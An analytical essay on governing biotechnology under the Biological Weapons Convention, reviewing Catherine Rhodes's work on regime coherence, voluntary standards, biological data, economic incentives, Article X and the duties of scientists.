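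In August the delegates were still arguing about who would sit on the committee. The draft treated equitable geographical representation more as an aim, and Niger wanted the text to require it as an outcome. The United States was the only delegation that didn't join a consensus on the point. The OPCW's board relies on an informal balance, but it has an established reputation, which a new committee would lack.

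Some governments also object to creating a science review before other measures are in place. In the UNIDIR survey, those least interested in a review said that it wasn't justified without verification, or before there was a body to promote peaceful cooperation under Article X. The Working Group has partly met the second objection by negotiating a cooperation mechanism alongside the scientific one, and delegates have even reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions mirror each other. As a result, a dispute about trade restrictions can now hold up scientific advice. The objection about verification is less convincing, because governments will need scientific advice to decide whether verification is feasible.

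The last worry is that governments will control the panel, or that the panel will start making policy. Revill and colleagues note that scientists may not know enough about the treaty's politics to recommend policy, and speakers at the UNIDIR event agreed that the panel should be strictly advisory. To protect the panel from government pressure, delegates have long agreed that its experts would act as individuals and not on behalf of the governments that nominate them.

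The experts would also declare conflicts of interest, but delegates couldn't agree on what should happen to someone who made a false declaration. Some feared that the rule would be ineffective without a penalty. Guthrie, writing for CBW Events, replied from experience on advisory committees that experts take these forms seriously because an incomplete one can damage their reputation and lose them future funding. This argument is less persuasive for an expert whose own government wants the omission than for an academic with a career to protect.

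A draft clause would also let governments examine the mechanism's work at each review conference and decide whether to renew its mandate. Delegates discussed the clause in August, according to a United Nations transcript. Regular review is sensible for an untested body, but if renewal needs consensus, any government that dislikes the mechanism's advice could shut it down.

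## What Rhodes draws from the Convention for governing fast-moving technology

A scientific panel would help one treaty keep up with research, but a single advance in biology can fall under rules on weapons, disease, trade and wildlife. Governments negotiated those rules decades apart and for different reasons. In the 2010 book on biotechnology, Rhodes examined whether the rules work together. The book rarely explains what its general argument means for the Convention.

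### Thirty-seven sets of rules and a test of coherence

Rhodes argued that countries can't control biotechnology alone, because diseases and techniques cross borders, and if one country bans an experiment, scientists can move it to another. She identified seven subjects where governments therefore need common rules: arms control, health, the environment, trade, drugs, development, and social and ethical effects. She counted 37 sets of international rules that apply to biotechnology in these areas, including voluntary guidance as well as binding treaties. Four concern weapons: the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions, the 1925 Geneva Protocol and a 1976 treaty against altering the environment as a method of war. The rest range from world trade agreements to the World Anti-Doping Code, which prohibits gene doping.

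Rules like these are supposed to tell a government what it must do and what it can expect of others. Suppose a government has to decide whether to let a company export a genetically engineered bacterium. Rhodes points out that the government may not know whether to apply the rules on trade, disease control, arms control, dangerous goods or biodiversity, or several of these. It also can't predict which rules the importing country will apply.

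To measure how well the 37 fit together, Rhodes built a model from rules that clearly do. Her main example is the Geneva Conventions on the victims of war and their protocols, which have one purpose, refer to each other, share a definition of a "grave breach" and have one guardian, the Red Cross. The UN drugs conventions and the rules on transporting dangerous goods also match the model closely. Rhodes searched the texts of the 37 for evidence of each of the model's sixteen characteristics. To identify a text's purpose, for example, she looked for an explicit statement in the main clauses, then in the preamble, and inferred it from other evidence only if neither contained one.

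| Characteristics | The 37 together | The Biological Weapons Convention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common purpose, principles, history and identity | No purpose or principle common to all; only nine mainly aim to control biotechnology | Shares principles with the other three weapons treaties, and a history with two of them |
| Cross-references, shared definitions, unifying provisions, complementary provisions | Some links, mostly within one subject; some trade and environmental rules contradict each other | Refers to the Geneva Protocol, but to none of the rules outside arms control |
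| Common structure, review procedures, enforcement, strength of force | Large differences, especially between binding and voluntary rules | Binding, with regular reviews, but no verification |
| Single organisation, self-contained, clear focus, full coverage | Fifteen organisations; the biggest gaps are in human genetics | No oversight body; review conferences have confirmed that it covers genetic engineering |

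Rhodes graded the 37 only as a set. The last column gathers remarks about the Convention from different chapters and isn't a separate score.

Rhodes finds that the set fails twelve of the sixteen tests and gets an ambiguous result on the other four. (The book's summary table has "no" against thirteen, but the difference hardly matters.) She concludes that this lack of coherence hinders thirteen of the fifteen functions of international rules, from defining states' obligations to settling disputes. The clearest conflict is over genetically modified organisms. The Cartagena Protocol on biosafety lets a country refuse to import one as a precaution, without full scientific proof of harm. World trade rules generally require evidence, so a government that follows the protocol could face a trade complaint.

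The test is harsh. Governments wrote the four Geneva Conventions together in 1949, whereas Rhodes grouped the 37 because they all affect one technology. There is little reason to expect the anti-doping code and the Biological Weapons Convention to share a purpose, and it isn't obvious that anyone suffers because they don't. Rhodes recognised part of this problem and left one characteristic, "self-contained", unscored because how she chose the rules made the test circular. The contradictions are therefore better evidence than the overall score. Arms control comes into only one of the book's six worked problems, the exported bacterium, and the difficulty there is uncertainty rather than contradiction.

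Overlap can also be useful. Rhodes notes that in 2002 the World Health Organization's member states recognised that its disease surveillance could help detect deliberate outbreaks. The Convention has no surveillance of its own, so it benefits from a system that governments built for another purpose.

Rhodes proposes a framework of principles that governments have already accepted. The framework need not be binding, and it would guide later changes to the rules. She rejects scrapping the existing rules, because that would leave years without any, and a single biotechnology treaty, because it would have too many subjects to cover. Meanwhile, the organisations in charge could cooperate more, as the World Intellectual Property Organization did when it gave the World Health Organization information on bird flu patents. Governments would still have to rank the principles, which Rhodes concedes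 would be very difficult. Those that disagree about precaution today would probably disagree about where to rank it.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the treaty

Rhodes treats the breadth of the Convention's ban as its main strength. The ban covers acquiring biological weapons as well as making them, so it addresses their spread from one country to another. Governments drafted it when the biotechnology revolution had barely begun, but review conferences have repeatedly confirmed that it covers genetic engineering and genome studies. Rhodes thinks such advances make the ban more important, because they make weapons easier and cheaper to produce.

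The only weakness Rhodes directly names is the Convention's lack of verification. She describes the Geneva Protocol as the only treaty that bans the *use* of biological weapons, which reads the Convention more narrowly than its states parties did in 1996. She sees the two treaties as depending on each other, because a state that is not allowed to keep such weapons is much less likely to use them.

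These judgments suggest, though Rhodes doesn't say so explicitly, that governments can write a prohibition that outlasts the technology of its day, but that the checks, advice and control lists around it need constant work.

### Voluntary standards and treaties

Voluntary guidance is one way to do that work faster. Treaty amendments need governments' formal acceptance, which takes a long time. The body in charge of a voluntary standard can usually revise it through a simpler process, which Rhodes gives as one reason such standards change more often. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH, formerly the OIE) has had a code for land animals since 1968, and by 2009 it had reached its eighteenth edition.

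In the 2015 teaching chapter, Rhodes follows one such change, simplified from a real case:

1. WOAH's Biological Standards Commission decides that the manual for veterinary laboratories needs more guidance on biological risks. It drafts a text and asks member states for comments.
2. A temporary group of experts helps revise the draft.
3. The Commission recommends the new text to the World Assembly, where the member states adopt it.
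4. WOAH adds the text to the online manual, without waiting for the next paper edition.
5. National veterinary authorities issue new guidance. Laboratories then write procedures and train their staff, who change how they work.

According to WOAH's *Biological Standards Commission*, the Commission has only six elected members, which probably helps it work quickly. The example is also relevant to biological weapons, because most of the pathogens people have used to develop them are animal pathogens (WOAH, 2024).

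The trade-off for this flexibility is a lack of legal force. A laboratory that ignores voluntary guidance breaks no international rule, and much of the guidance on Rhodes's list has no procedure for enforcement or disputes. Rhodes responds that voluntary rules don't necessarily influence governments less than binding ones. Animal health standards support her point, but for a reason that doesn't apply to weapons. A binding world trade agreement treats WOAH's standards as a legitimate basis for restricting imports, so a country that ignores them can lose customers. When WOAH revised its standard on mad cow disease, Australia could have lost its official status as a "negligible" risk, with consequences for its beef trade, according to CEBRA (2025), a biosecurity research centre at the University of Melbourne.

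That revision ran from 2018 to 2023, so voluntary standards aren't always quick to change either. Rhodes's 2015 chapter gives another example, the World Health Organization's voluntary *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, which the organization had last updated in 2004. Guidance seems to change quickly when the change is technical and somebody has the job of making it, but governments have good reason to fight over a revision that threatens a country's exports.

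It follows that, for the Convention, guidance suits laboratory safety and training, where most people want to do the right thing, but would do little to stop a government that wanted a weapon. Rhodes doesn't propose it as a substitute for the ban. McNeil (2021), in *Science, Policy & Genetic Technologies*, reports a more modest version of the idea from a Cambridge podcast about gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread unusually fast through a wild population. Rhodes suggested on the podcast that voluntary guidance could be a transitional measure while existing bodies adapt.

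### Rules for materials and biological data

A faster procedure doesn't help much if the rules cover the wrong thing. Most regulation of biology deals with physical material, such as samples and organisms, but scientists increasingly work with digital gene sequences. Rhodes raised this problem in *Governing Biotechnology, From Avian Flu to Genetically-Modified Babies with Catherine Rhodes*, a November 2018 podcast interview from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. She wanted regulators to learn how scientists share this information, and how much of it needs to stay open, before writing rules that "might enclose it".

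Rhodes addresses the security side in her 2020 slides, where she quotes a 2019 article arguing that biological information, more than material, is becoming the main security concern. She also quotes the 2017 horizon scan she co-wrote, on the danger that someone could tamper with a digital DNA sequence so that researchers unknowingly produce a harmful organism. Customs checks for physical samples would not detect such tampering.

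Rhodes doesn't say what this means for the Convention, but it probably threatens the ban itself less than the controls around it. Article I forbids *developing* biological weapons, so a government that designs one on a computer is arguably in breach before it grows anything. But export licences and laboratory locks mostly control physical things.

In the interview Rhodes was wary of restricting data, but in the slides she warned about information that can do harm. Both concerns are reasonable, but they are in tension. Someone would have to decide which sequences are too dangerous to share, and she offers no test for that.

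### The economic reward for weak rules

Governments may hesitate to adopt rules even when they know which ones they need. Rhodes told the Future of Life Institute that the drive for economic growth is "a real barrier to collective state action". Governments fund the life sciences, artificial intelligence and other new technologies because they expect growth from them. A country that sees an advantage in regulating a technology less than its rivals has a strong incentive to do so. Rhodes would like to slow some technologies down until people understand the risks, but she called the idea "hugely controversial" and hard to sell.

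Her evidence is a few cases. In one, from the 2010 book, Britain's fertility regulator refused to let a couple use embryo testing to have a child who could be a tissue match for a sibling, so they went to the United States. In the interview, Rhodes said that the United States had paused experiments that gave viruses dangerous new abilities and that China, according to the transcript, then "wrapped up" its own. She was giving an example of countries racing each other, so she more likely said "ramped up", but the case is thin evidence either way.

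Whether a government gains by regulating less depends on whether its customers and neighbours reward strict rules or lax ones. Australia had a financial interest in meeting WOAH's standard, because importers cared about it. Almost every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, although its inspections burden their chemical industries. Rhodes also pointed out that researchers working on gene drives had themselves asked for guidance on managing the risks.

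Rhodes's argument would be stronger if she distinguished the ban on biological weapons from the inspections and export controls that support it. The ban costs honest companies almost nothing, because they don't sell such weapons, but inspections and export controls do cost them money. One of the American objections to the verification protocol in 2001 was the burden on drug and biotechnology companies. Economic incentives therefore help explain why states accept the ban but resist the means of checking it.

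### Risk that comes from governance

Rhodes's broadest claim is that danger comes from how people govern a technology as well as from the technology itself. "It's never down to the technology," she said in the Future of Life Institute interview, because people decide how to develop and use it. Rules often lag behind the technology, and some of the risk arises because "we may just not be governing something properly".

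Gene drives are one example. McNeil reports Rhodes's point that the rules on moving modified organisms across borders focus on plants, while some of the best-known proposals for gene drives involve mosquitoes. Rhodes also thought that some of the danger comes less from malicious people than from well-meaning people who haven't thought through the consequences. A treaty against hostile use isn't designed to address such mistakes.

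Existing rules can fail. In the week of the interview, news broke that a researcher in China claimed to have edited the genes of human babies. Rhodes said that the funder, the university, the government and the researcher's colleagues should all have been able to notice and intervene, but apparently none did. The Convention has a similar problem because it lacks verification, which can tempt suspicious states to cheat.

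Taken literally, the claim is too easy to defend, since almost any disaster looks like a failure of governance afterwards. It can also make the technology seem less important than it is. If engineering a dangerous pathogen becomes cheaper, the same weak treaty leaves people in more danger. Rhodes appears to accept this, because the 2020 slides put scientific advances first among the problems. In the interview she admitted she had no answer to where the risk comes from. The claim is more useful as advice to examine institutions along with inventions than as a way to measure risk.

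### Article X and inequality

The slides also list global justice among the problems. The peaceful exchange promised in Article X is a large part of what the Convention offers many poorer countries. Under the same article, the treaty should not hamper its members' economic or technological development.

Rhodes lists several ways inequality and broken promises can become security problems. Countries with weak health systems and few laboratories are less able to detect and contain an outbreak, which weakens preparedness everywhere. Broken promises destroy trust, so governments have less reason to join efforts to manage new technologies. Cooperation suffers in general, and may well suffer most in a crisis. Rhodes adds that inequality could motivate "bad actors". Her responses include Article X, stronger health systems, and enough local scientific capacity to develop products such as low-cost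 diagnostic tests.

The 2010 book gives an example of distrust blocking even urgent help. In 2002 Zambia refused food aid containing genetically modified products while part of its population faced starvation. Rhodes explains that some developing countries felt forced to accept these products before getting answers to their questions about safety and export markets. Companies had designed most of the crops for farmers in rich countries.

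It's hard to dispute that a country without laboratories will identify an outbreak late, but the claim about motives is much weaker. It appears as one line on a slide, with no evidence. The largest known biological weapons programmes also belonged to the United States and the Soviet Union, neither of which was a poor country.

Generous sharing under Article X could also help a weapons programme. The risk is serious for some fermentation equipment but much smaller for diagnostic tests and disease surveillance, which do a lot for public health and would be of little use to a weapon-maker. Rhodes doesn't rank kinds of assistance this way, though her choice of diagnostics as an example is consistent with it.

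### The duties of scientists, policymakers and the public

Rhodes doesn't think scientists should carry the responsibility alone. In the Future of Life Institute interview, she discussed the experiments that made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for humans. The researchers had approval for the work, but when they came to publish it, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the papers not appear in full. Security specialists had expected such a case for about a decade but hadn't explained their concerns well to scientists. Rhodes concluded that people need to consider misuse when they design a project, because by the time a journal has the paper, it may be too late to contain the information.

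In the 2020 slides, Rhodes wants scientists to press governments to strengthen the Convention, take part in scientific advice and reviews, help other countries build capacity, and uphold the norm against misuse. She also wants them to take responsibility for safety and security in their own work and join discussions about hazardous information.

Scientists already have to think about patients, laboratory animals and the environment, and Rhodes acknowledged in the interview that issues can fall off the agenda. She said that many biologists don't know how closely scientists were involved in past weapons programmes. Some dangers are also hard for any one researcher to foresee. For example, one might improve a way to disperse particles while another, in an unrelated field, studies a microbe, and someone else could combine the two. Rhodes therefore wants academies and professional associations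 to do much of the policy work on scientists' behalf.

Rhodes expects policymakers to make clear which threats they take seriously, because scientists can't be expected to worry about dangers governments never mention. Policymakers also need to learn more science. Rhodes mentioned "mini universities", about a week of short updates for negotiators before talks begin. The public should help decide how much risk to accept for what benefit. The bird flu work, for example, could have helped the world prepare for a pandemic, but it also carried great risks.

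The public has the vaguest role of the three groups. Rhodes doesn't say how people would make such a decision, and under the Convention diplomats decide by consensus. Sharing the duty also lets each group wait for the others to act.

Rhodes put some hope in peer pressure. She was impressed by how quickly gene-editing researchers condemned the experiment on babies, and thought this reaction would discourage others. It probably would deter a scientist who wants to publish and keep the respect of colleagues, but it would have much less effect on someone in a secret state laboratory, because colleagues elsewhere don't know about the work.
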